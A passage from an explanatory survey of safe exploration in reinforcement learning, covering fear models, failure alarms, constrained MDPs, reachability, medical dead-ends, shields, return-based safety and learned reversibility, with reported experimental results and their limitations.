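One robot's examples of unsafe states could, however, help another robot. Mani and colleagues train a network to predict how many steps remain until an unsafe state, which is a finer version of the fear radius. They add the prediction to what the agent observes instead of subtracting it from the reward. A network trained on one navigation task and then left unchanged helped an agent learn a second task faster and meet its safety limit sooner. But the first examples still have to come from failures. A simulated hand learning to turn a pen without earlier examples dropped it about 4,800 times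 in training, compared with 6,700 times without the network. Mani and colleagues also note that the network would rate the start of a long one-way track as safe even if the track led to disaster, because so many steps remained.

Because Sanchez and colleagues already knew where the danger was, they could teach the agent some caution without letting it die first. They prepared 38 short sequences in which the agent approached a fatal boundary and 38 harmless ones, then trained a memory network to penalise behaviour that resembled the first set. At low and middle thresholds, episodes lasted 129 and 135 steps on average, compared with 115 without the penalty. At the highest threshold, they lasted only 108. None of the agents learned the task reliably. Their average rewards were 0.001 or less, whereas an earlier method with access to an optimal policy scored 0.769.

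### Fear of the unfamiliar

Some recent methods try to do without examples of harm by treating unfamiliarity as a warning. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines fear as a weighted sum of the predicted probability of a violation and the uncertainty of the models making the prediction. The probability estimate is learned from recorded violations, but the uncertainty can rise in a new situation even if nothing has gone wrong there yet. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, and the agent learns from the expert's actions.

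In deliberately difficult test scenarios based on recorded Waymo drives, this agent collided 13.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for a standard algorithm and 29.0% for an earlier fear-based method. In normal scenarios it still collided 8.8% of the time. The expert was another driving policy that the researchers had trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulator, so much of the trial and error had already happened there.

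*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains an alarm only on successful robot runs. The alarm goes off when the current run differs too much from them. The best version in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots, where guessing would give 50%. In a later comparison on three other robot tasks, *ReAP* (2026) reports between 63% and 89% for the most reliable of these alarms.

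So an alarm can detect many failures without any examples of failure. But it measures unfamiliarity, so a strange towel can set it off as easily as a pit. In changed surroundings, alarms calibrated on familiar runs sometimes flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. A robot could also come to harm through a sequence of familiar states, which would not trigger the alarm.

General-purpose models might supply the missing knowledge of harm, since they have learned from many pictures and descriptions of accidents. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) proposes using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, to compare a racing car's camera view with descriptions of an imminent crash. In one simulated run, the danger score rose several steps before the collision. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, looked for such a rise before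 collisions in the same racing environment and found no evidence of one. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its total cost exceeded four times the permitted budget. Adding CLIP's scores to the training reduced the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest of three driving settings, but the rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest.

In a follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found that a safety score built from CLIP changed about twenty steps before contact. But the change was larger when obstacles were far away than when they were close, and it persisted when the researchers negated the captions that described safe driving. The score mostly measured how closely the view resembled a car on a racetrack, and the view loses that resemblance when the car drifts off course. In the hardest driving setting, replacing the score with a constant left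 the catastrophe rate about the same.

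## Catastrophe as a broken limit or a point of no return

A fear penalty and a reward go into the same sum, so enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Safety engineers usually state in advance what must not happen, then look for the best performance within those limits. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning should do the same. A designer cannot calculate beforehand how large a penalty will produce the level of safety they want. Even a penalty that makes the finished policy safe does not make the agent safe while it is still learning.

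OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for this approach, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of setting the fine in advance, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car's collision rate falls to that level.

### The constrained MDP

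The standard mathematical version comes from Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A constrained MDP is an MDP with a separate cost c at each step and a limit d. The agent has to find the policy that

maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen by chance. The designer decides which events have a cost. Because the limit applies to an average, no single event can break it. A policy that has just crashed a car may comply with the limit, and a policy that has never crashed one may not.

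The most common way to enforce the limit is with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which does the job of the fine. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

and the algorithm keeps adjusting λ. It raises λ while the expected cost is above d, and lowers it, though never below 0, while the cost is under d. The fear factor of Lipton and colleagues also multiplies a measure of danger, but they chose its final value by hand.

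Baumann and colleagues' delivery robot averages about 89 points per trip on the direct route, with a 1% chance of destruction, and 80 points on the safe route. Suppose destruction has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.005 per trip, and there is no discounting. Then λ ends up at 900, where the expected penalty on the direct route, 900 × 0.01 = 9, cancels that route's advantage. At any lower λ the robot always goes direct and exceeds the limit, and at any higher λ it always takes the safe route. The best policy within the limit picks a route by coin toss and averages 84.5 points. Its chance of destruction is exactly the limit of 0.005, because taking less risk would earn less.

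*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the agent may violate the limit while the multiplier is still adapting. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy near the limit throughout training. Their algorithm, CPO, changes the policy in small steps. At each step, it considers only policies close to the current one, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within d. The predictions can be wrong, but the expected cost of the new policy is at most

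d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and ε is the largest effect on expected cost, in any state, of following the new policy for one step. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε, so the theorem guarantees little unless ε is tiny.

Ray and colleagues compared the two methods in 18 simulated environments, where robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards such as fragile vases. The limit was 25 steps with unsafe contact per 1,000-step episode. CPO earned 78% as much reward as a standard agent without a limit, but its excess over the limit was still 59% of that agent's. Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms cut the excess by about 97% and 98%, but earned only 24% and 33% of the reward. These results contradicted those from 2017, although Achiam was an author of both papers.

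*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar trade-off. It tested seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A Lagrangian method stayed within the limit in 96% of these 24 cases, but earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only two. P3O did so in eight, the most of any method, but stayed within the limit in only 71% of cases. When the agents had to learn from camera images, none of the methods tried learned a meaningful policy for five of the eight tasks.

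### What an average permits

Tomilin and colleagues also call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same limit for Safety Gymnasium, another widely used benchmark. In Ray and colleagues' environments, this limit allows a robot to be in unsafe contact with something 2.5% of the time, which may be acceptable when the object is a simulated vase.

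Suppose that a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode. The limit then permits an expected 100 catastrophes over 10,000 episodes. The delivery robot could take the direct route every time without breaking the limit. A company that replaced each destroyed robot would lose about 100 of them in 10,000 trips. If nobody could replace the robot, it would have a 37% chance of surviving its first 100 trips and practically no chance of surviving 10,000.

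Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 counts as 0.0066, so a policy that is certain to cause a catastrophe at step 500 complies with a limit of 0.01. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by giving every violation the same cost, no matter when it occurs.

An average also doesn't show how the damage is spread across episodes. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can at each step go left, which brings 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of damage, or go right and end the episode. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If the damage only has to average 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies earn the same reward on average, but the second does more than 5 units of damage in a third of episodes, and 20 or more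 in about one episode in 38.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety limit.

| Type of limit | What it requires | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average cost per episode is at most d | A few very bad episodes |
| Chance constraint | The probability of any violation in an episode is at most some small number | Unlimited damage in the episodes that do go wrong |
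| Limit at every step | The expected cost of each step stays below a threshold | Small risks that add up over many steps |
| Limit of zero | The probability of any violation is 0 | No violations, but perhaps no useful policy either |

Risk still accumulates over repeated episodes or steps when a constraint limits the probability of catastrophe in each one. A chance constraint of 1% per episode permits about 100 catastrophic episodes in 10,000, and a risk of 0.001 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 steps.

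It matters whether the limit covers the agent's whole working life. The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so a lifetime limit of 0.01 expected violations keeps the chance of any violation at or below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost limit can imply a chance constraint, though the two are not equivalent. A lifetime risk of 1%, spread evenly over 10,000 episodes, allows a risk of one in a million per episode. For an agent that runs forever, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest risk allowances that shrink with time, 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) at step t, which add up to ε. The first step gets 61% of the total and the hundredth gets 0.006%.

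Limiting the average cost to zero is the same as limiting the probability of any cost to zero, because costs cannot be negative. Driving on a public road always carries some risk of an accident, so the only policy that meets this limit may be to stay parked. This is why *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes unconditional guarantees as often too conservative.

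### The point of no return

Designers often attach the cost to a set of forbidden states, such as those in which a car touches a wall. But an agent that checks only whether its next state is forbidden may detect the danger too late to avoid it.

A car moving at speed v with a maximum braking deceleration of a needs a distance of at least v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 40 m. If the car is 30 m from a wall and has no room to steer around it, a crash is already unavoidable. Even with full braking, the car hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. Its total cost is still zero until the impact because it has touched nothing.

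Reachability analysis finds such states by working backwards from the forbidden set. It adds every state from which all available actions lead into that set, then repeats this step with the enlarged set until there is nothing left to add. The result contains every state from which no policy can stay out of the forbidden set. The remaining states, which viability theory calls the viability kernel, are those from which some policy can stay safe forever. For this car, the boundary between the two sets lies v²/10 from the wall, which is 40 m at 20 m/s and 10 m at 10 m/s. If outcomes depend on chance, a cautious version also adds any state in which every action carries some risk of entering the set.

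Since a moving car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, engineers describe the boundary with a function. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains the usual method. Each state gets a number, typically its distance from the forbidden set, with negative numbers inside the set. Dynamic programming then computes the lowest number the car will reach from each starting state if it does its best to stay safe. A crash is unavoidable from any state where this minimum is negative.

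*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) notes that the set of doomed states grows, and the safe set shrinks, as the calculation's time horizon gets longer. The car 30 m from the wall passes a check with a one-second horizon but fails one with a three-second horizon.

The irrecoverable states of Thomas and colleagues are points of no return, but the danger states of Lipton and colleagues need not be. A car parked one metre from a wall is in a danger state, yet its driver can easily avoid a crash.

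"No return" here means no return to safety, and safety depends on which states the designer has forbidden. Even a bump that costs nothing to repair can have a point of no return if the designer forbids it. If the designer of the depot world forbids only the pit, the walled garden counts as safe, because a robot inside it can never reach the pit.

### Dead-ends

In 2019, Fatemi and co-authors introduced a related idea, the dead-end, to guide agents as they explore. A dead-end is a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does, though that outcome may be many steps away. They also proposed a security condition. If an action leads to a dead-end or to immediate failure with probability at least p, the policy may choose that action with probability at most 1 − p. For example, if an action has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the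 time, and it must never choose an action that is certain to lead to one.

The condition therefore makes an agent choose an action less often the more likely it is to lead to a dead-end, but bans the action only if a dead-end is certain. If an action has a 50% chance of leading to a dead-end, the agent may still choose it half the time, which gives a 25% chance of ending up in one. That risk is acceptable for an explorer with many lives, but not for a patient.

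Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to intensive care in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They measure each treatment's danger with an undiscounted MDP whose only reward is −1 when a patient dies. The negative of a treatment's value in this MDP is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. A second MDP, with a reward of 1 for recovery, gives the highest achievable probability of recovery and serves as a check on the first.

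Fatemi and colleagues applied this method to the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 44 measurements of the patient's condition. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised each patient's history, and two others estimated the values in the two MDPs. They held back 2,942 patients for testing, 282 of whom had died.

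In theory, the probability of death from a dead-end is exactly 1. The networks' estimates are too imprecise for that test, so the researchers chose thresholds that best separated survivors from non-survivors. They set the thresholds for a red flag at an estimated 25% risk of death and 75% chance of recovery, and judged each patient's state by the median estimate across all 25 treatments. A red flag is a warning of high risk, and Fatemi and colleagues say it should not be read as a mathematical dead-end.

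Twenty-four hours before death, red flags marked more than 12% of the treatments that non-survivors received, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Up to 48 hours before death, the method identified 2.7% of non-survivors as already past saving, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Far more patients survived than died, so in the test group these last two rates amount to at most about eight patients who died and five who lived. Persistent flags were more informative, since 32.6% of non-survivors stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

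The researchers also looked at 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag. The estimates for survivors and non-survivors were similar until the flag and diverged afterwards. The networks estimated that better treatments had been available than the ones these patients received, even for those who recovered. Fatemi and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the dead-ends may have been preventable.

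Hospital records cannot establish that, however, because they only show what happened under the treatments doctors chose, and a state is a dead-end only if no treatment they could have chosen would have saved the patient. The networks have to extrapolate to the treatments that doctors didn't choose. Doctors also tend to give the most aggressive treatment to the sickest patients, so a treatment can look deadly because of who received it. The study leaves separating these effects to future work. It also considers only fluids and vasopressors, so a patient whom neither could save might still have benefited from surgery or another antibiotic.

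The outcome data are also uncertain, because the study counts the last entry in a non-survivor's record as the death, and in some cases that entry comes when the patient asks to stop treatment. Such a patient can look like one whom no treatment could have saved. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to assess its advice, and they warn against using it to deny anyone care. If doctors gave up on flagged patients, more of those patients would die, and the new records would make the flags look correct.

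### Learned critics and shields

Reachability analysis requires a model of how the world responds to actions. Without one, an agent can learn a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future violation. A shield then replaces any action whose estimated risk is too high. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker also replaces risky actions, but it learns which ones to replace from examples of human decisions instead of a forbidden set.

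The critic's estimate depends on what it assumes about the agent's later behaviour. If it assumes that a beginner's mistakes will continue, it will rate many states as hopeless that a competent driver could handle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) therefore judges each state by the safest behaviour possible from that state, which gives the agent more room to explore. Goodall and Belardinelli train a separate backup policy whose only objective is to avoid violations. Their shield allows an action only if the backup policy could then take over and keep the risk within the limit for that step.

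The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer knows. With an exact model, the guarantee holds from the first step. With a model estimated from experience, the agent must first try every action in every state many times. The number of tries grows with (H/ε)², where H is how many steps ahead a violation may lie and ε is smaller than the risk allowed per step. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, this factor alone is 100 million. Because the agent must also try accelerating towards the wall, it would have to crash many times before the guarantee held. For an agent without any model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove only that the policy becomes safe as learning converges.

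In practice, shields often work well even when they don't meet such conditions. Goodall and Belardinelli tested theirs in Seaquest, the game in which intrinsic fear had raised the score without reducing deaths. Under two different sets of rules about oxygen, divers and enemies, their agent scored higher than the alternatives and rarely broke the rules. Under one set, an agent without a shield also rarely broke the rules, because those rules closely matched good play.

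Other recent work tries to reduce what the designer has to know:

- *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned critic, and its theory covers only environments without chance.
- *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans for a range of possible models, because errors in a single best estimate can invalidate the guarantee. It promises safety with high confidence, both during and after learning.
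- *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* learns the probabilities of moving between states, but assumes that the designer already knows all the states and which moves are possible.
- Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, assess a whole manoeuvre at once instead of a single action. In navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer with no loss of performance.

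### Wrong models and missing entries

Such a guarantee holds only for the supplied model and forbidden set. Suppose the car's shield assumes dry-road braking of 5 m/s², but rain has halved it to 2.5 m/s². The shield lets the car get within 40 m of the wall at 20 m/s, then brakes as hard as it can. The car needs 80 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

A gap in the forbidden set can be harder to notice. Suppose the designer of the depot world assigns a cost to the dent but forgets the pit. A robot that enters the pit then satisfies every type of limit in the table, including a limit of zero. Reachability analysis does not help, because it works backwards from the dent. It would rank the pit among the safest states, since a robot at the bottom can never reach the ramp.

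Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. They answer that agents can learn costs from human judgments, just as they can learn rewards, and that prohibitions should carry over better from one task to another. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. This is a good reason to write prohibitions separately, but such prohibitions only help with harms that someone has thought of or can recognise. A rule that the robot must always be able to return to the depot would exclude the pit without anyone having to list it. Ray and colleagues reject such rules as a general definition of safety because they also forbid good irreversible actions, such as entering the garden.

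## Catastrophe as a state with no return

Moldovan and Abbeel formally defined safety by the rule that an agent must always be able to return. They start with the example of a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it just off the ground, puts it down again, and stays so low that switching off the motor would still land it safely. The novice does not need to know all the ways a helicopter can crash, as long as there is always a way to end the flight safely.

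### A way home at any moment

A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at any time could switch to a return policy and reach its home state with probability at least δ. Moldovan and Abbeel don't require certainty because nearly every real system has some small chance that an unlucky run of events will break it.

In symbols, an outbound policy π_o is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

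E_β E_{π_o} [ E_{π_r} [B] ] ≥ δ

In the formula, B is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't, so E_{π_r}[B] is the probability of getting home from wherever the agent is at the recall. E_{π_o} averages this over the places where the agent might be, which depend on the outbound policy, chance and the time of the recall. E_β averages over the agent's belief β, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work. If a skier is 90% sure that a valley has a lift, skiing down and waiting there is safe at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.95.

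In Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, the recall comes at each step with probability 1 − γ. This gives distant dangers little weight, just as discounting does in a constrained MDP. At γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to enter the pit at step 500 unless recalled first is still δ-safe at δ = 0.99, because the recall has a 99.3% chance of coming earlier. The algorithm replans after every step, so it would reject this policy as step 500 approached.

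### Why simpler definitions fail

Moldovan and Abbeel also considered three definitions that look more natural, and found a counterexample to each.

Safety depends on the whole policy, so it can't be captured by labeling individual states and actions as safe or unsafe. In one small MDP, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 while the other is certain to end in a state it can never leave. How often a policy visits a state matters too. If a robot on a track beside the pit has a 10% chance of slipping in on each pass, it has a 90% chance of getting home after one pass and a 35% chance after ten.

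The formula requires a single return policy for all the worlds the agent considers possible, because a way back can exist without the agent knowing which way it is. Suppose the robot goes through a one-way door into a hall with two exits. One leads to the depot and the other to the pit, and the robot has no idea which is which. A safe route home exists in either case, so a rule requiring only that a way back exists would let the robot enter the hall, but any return policy it picks has a 50% chance of ending in the pit.

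The third definition replaces the agent's belief with one average world. Suppose the robot must climb a rock to get home and thinks there is an 80% chance that the rock is low enough. If it is too high, the robot will fail however often it tries. In the average world, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier failures, so the chance of getting home within three attempts appears to be 99.2%. The true figure is still 80%, because the rock's height does not change between attempts.

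### A stricter test that is easier to check

Checking δ-safety exactly can be very difficult. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their proof turns one of those problems, 3SAT, into a journey home. The route passes through a row of junctions with three doors each. Hidden switches open and close the doors, and one switch may control doors at several junctions. The agent considers every setting of the switches equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home only if at least one setting opens a door at every junction. Solving the 3SAT problem means finding out whether such a setting exists, and with 20 switches there are already more than a million settings.

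Their algorithm therefore checks a stricter condition that takes much less computation. It uses the average world after all, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[min(0, P − p)]

Here P is the probability of moving from s to a particular next state, p is the average of P under the agent's belief, and the sum covers all next states. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected figure never exceeds the true probability of return, so any policy that passes the stricter test is δ-safe.

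For a move that either always works or never does, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt. The rock has p = 0.8, so the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. In the average world, the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average, for a total penalty of 0.4. The corrected probability of return is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, against a true value of 0.8. The algorithm therefore estimates the risk of getting stuck at 40%, twice the true risk of 20%, and at δ = 0.7 it would forbid a move that the definition allows. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their experiments.

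The algorithm then plans in two steps. It first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy from every state, with the penalties included. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the policy that explores most while keeping the corrected probability of return above δ. The constraint is on this probability rather than on a cost.

### Why the cautious rover explored more

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real height data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees, so it could not climb back up many of the slopes it went down. Its task was to learn the shape of the terrain in 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel measured its progress by how much it reduced entropy, the uncertainty left in its map.

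| Required probability of return (δ) | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Its exploration method would have been efficient in an ergodic world, where it could have climbed out. The rovers with a requirement avoided such places and could keep exploring. But a rover that had to meet δ = 0.98 only in the average world, without the correction, did as badly as the one with no requirement.

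Among the cautious rovers, those with a lower δ learned more, and at δ = 1 safe exploration was not possible. But 0.70 isn't necessarily the best setting, because it accepts up to a 30% chance of having no way back, and these results come from a single map. Caution also helped exploration in many randomly generated grid worlds, where the agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. The safe explorer uncovered more of the map in these worlds than the standard explorers did.

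### Safe ground as well as a way back

A robot may be able to get home and still suffer damage on the way, as with the dent in the depot world, which passes the return test. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore combines the need for a way back with a safety limit. The robot may visit a state only if the state meets the limit and the robot can both reach it and return from it through states that also meet the limit.

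The robot does not know in advance which states meet the limit, so it has to estimate whether they are safe before visiting them. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity at unmeasured places and gives a margin of error for each prediction. The margin is usually narrow near earlier measurements and wide far from them. The method also assumes a maximum rate at which safety can change. Suppose a safety score must stay above 0 and can change by at most 2 per metre. If the robot is confident that the score at its current position is at least 3, it can treat everything within 1.5 metres as safe. It can then measure the score at the edge of the known safe area and extend it from there.

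Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never breaks the limit and eventually finds the whole region that the robot can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. Moldovan and Abbeel do not guarantee complete exploration. The proof by Turchetta and colleagues assumes that the robot starts on ground known to be safe, that each move has a known and certain result, and that the designer knows how smoothly safety varies. Some such assumptions are unavoidable, because if safety could change abruptly anywhere, the robot could learn whether the next step was safe only by taking it.

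The test again used a simulated piece of Mars, this time 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. The full method explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. When the researchers removed the return condition, the rover obeyed the slope limit but got stuck. When they kept the return condition and removed the limit, the rover drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe slope. The return test depends on an accurate model of how the agent can move, but the rover's model treated Mars as flat, so every place seemed to have a way back.

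The guarantee did not strictly cover this experiment, because Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires. They were aiming for safety at each step instead of over the whole run, and they say that Moldovan and Abbeel had made the same choice. In Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, this choice means that each new plan treats the rover's current position as home. If a move turns out to be one-way, the next plan only has to preserve a way back to the new position, not to the original landing site.

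Mapping the whole safe region can also waste time. A follow-up paper, *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019), presents an algorithm called GoOSE that checks the safety only of places that matter for the robot's task. GoOSE receives suggestions from an ordinary learning method that ignores safety. If a suggested place is not yet known to be safe, the robot takes measurements nearby until it can approve the suggestion or rule it out.

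Both algorithms assume that the robot always moves as intended. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to robots that skid or slip. A state counts as returnable only if the robot has an action there with some chance of bringing it closer to the safe area and no chance of taking it outside the set of returnable states. The robot may slip many times, but it can always try again, so it eventually gets back with probability 1.

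The tests used eight simulated maps where a move went in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise veered off diagonally. In 80 trials, the new method always reached its goal without breaking the safety limit. A version of GoOSE, modified to check its next intended step, reached the goal in 35% of trials and broke the limit in the other 65%.

The return condition is harder to keep in a continuous space, where the robot can be at infinitely many positions, so Shinde and colleagues dropped it there. They acknowledge that they can then no longer guarantee that the robot will finish its task. Over 425 runs, the method reached the goal in 70% and broke the limit in 7%, compared with 42% and 50% for the modified GoOSE. The remaining 23% of runs did neither. Loosening the safety margin whenever the robot ran out of targets raised the success rate to 88% and the violation rate to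 10%.

### Learning which actions can be undone

These methods all need a model of how the agent moves. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) try to learn from experience alone which actions are reversible.

"There Is No Turning Back" defines the degree of reversibility φ(s, a) as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to state s after taking action a in it. A variant, φ_K(s, a), counts only returns within K steps. An action is reversible if φ = 1. In a deterministic environment, φ is always 0 or 1, since the agent either has a route back or doesn't.

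In the depot world, φ is 1 for going to the ramp and 0 for going to the pit or the garden. The pit and the garden score the same because the definition ignores rewards. The score depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state included dents in the robot's bodywork, going to the ramp would also score 0, because the robot would come back dented.

Calculating φ directly would require a search through all possible policies. Grinsztajn and colleagues instead ask which of two situations usually comes first when both occur in the same run. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball. When someone drops a glass, the intact glass on the table always comes before the broken glass on the floor. A ball bounces back up, so "on the floor" comes before "at table height" about as often as after it.

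A neural network learns this by predicting which of two observations from the same run, presented in random order, came first. It needs no human labels, because the recorded times supply the answers. An action's estimated reversibility is the probability that the state before the action appears later than the state that resulted from it. This is 0 for the glass and about 0.5 for the ball.

### Penalising or rejecting irreversible actions

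Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward when an action looks hard to reverse, so the agent will still take such an action if the reward is large enough. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) checks each action before the agent takes it. If the estimate is below a threshold, RAC rejects the action and keeps drawing others from the policy until one passes. RAC works much like Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, except that it learns from the order of events instead of a person's decisions.

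In Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, an agent trained with the RAE penalty and no normal reward still learned to reach the maximum score of 200 steps. When the limit was raised to 50,000 steps, an agent that chose its actions at random reached the new maximum using RAC with a threshold of 0.4. Two standard learning algorithms, DQN and M-DQN, managed at best 1,152 and 2,801 steps. RAC had learned its estimates from random runs that lasted about 20 steps on average.

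This result is striking, but Cart-Pole suits the method unusually well. A falling pole is hard to recover, and keeping it upright is the entire task, so an agent that learns to avoid irreversible actions has nothing else to learn.

In the grass task, an agent gets a reward of 1 for crossing a 10 × 10 grid to its destination. Any grass it steps on turns brown permanently, but this does not reduce its reward, so the task tests safety separately from the goal. An ordinary agent walked across the grass, while an agent with RAE learned to follow a stone path. With RAC and a threshold of 0.2, the agent spoiled no grass in any of ten training runs, although it learned more slowly.

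However, RAC had learned what happens to grass from recorded runs of a random agent that was free to trample it, so the clean record covers only the later training. As with Lipton and colleagues' fear model, the first examples had to come from real mistakes.

The penalty was more useful in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. A box in the wrong corner makes the level impossible to finish. Ferret estimates that only about 1% of actions are irreversible, so learning to recognise them is hard. Some actions also look irreversible when they aren't. In one example, the player has pushed a box against a wall and needs at least 17 moves to restore the original position.

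An agent with RAE learned to solve nearly all of 1,000 levels and did better than the same agent without RAE. About half of Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible push, often because a target is next to a wall. The agent could make those pushes because the reward for finishing a level outweighed the penalty. A perfect version of RAC would have rejected them and left those levels unsolved.

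RAC also depends on a well-chosen threshold. In another test, a random agent walked near a cliff for up to 250 steps. Without wind, a threshold of 0.1 kept it alive for all 250. When wind pushed it towards the cliff 10% of the time, it survived an average of 56 steps with the same threshold and 248.5 with a threshold of 0.4. But in the grass task, a threshold that high stopped the agent from reaching its goal. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest starting at 0.5 and lowering the threshold until the agent can do its task. That is reasonable in a simulator, where a bad setting does no real damage.

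### What the estimate can prove

The order of events depends on the agent's behavior as well as on the world. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the garage, the network may wrongly predict that it is impossible to go from the garage to the kitchen. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by using agents whose policies keep changing and stay partly random.

They also prove a theorem that connects the estimate to true reversibility. Suppose the agent takes every available action with probability at least ρ in every state. If an action is reversible within K steps, its estimated reversibility is at least

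ρᴷ / 2

Even a badly chosen policy will take the right K actions in a row with probability at least ρᴷ. If the estimate is below ρᴷ/2, the action is therefore not reversible within K steps.

In practice, this proof is almost never available. An agent with four actions that chooses at random 10% of the time has ρ = 0.1/4 = 0.025. For K = 5, the threshold is 0.025⁵/2, or about 5 in a billion. Any estimate above that is compatible with an action the agent could undo in five steps. For the Sokoban box that takes 17 moves to restore, the same agent would need an estimate below about 3 in 10²⁸. The researchers trained their Sokoban network on 20 million pairs of observations. Even if every pair had concerned the same action, an event with a frequency of 5 in a billion would probably never have occurred.

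The thresholds that worked in the experiments, such as 0.2 and 0.4, are tens of millions of times larger. The tests support using them in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them. An action that the agent rarely undoes may be reversible by a route it hasn't found, and RAC is then needlessly strict.

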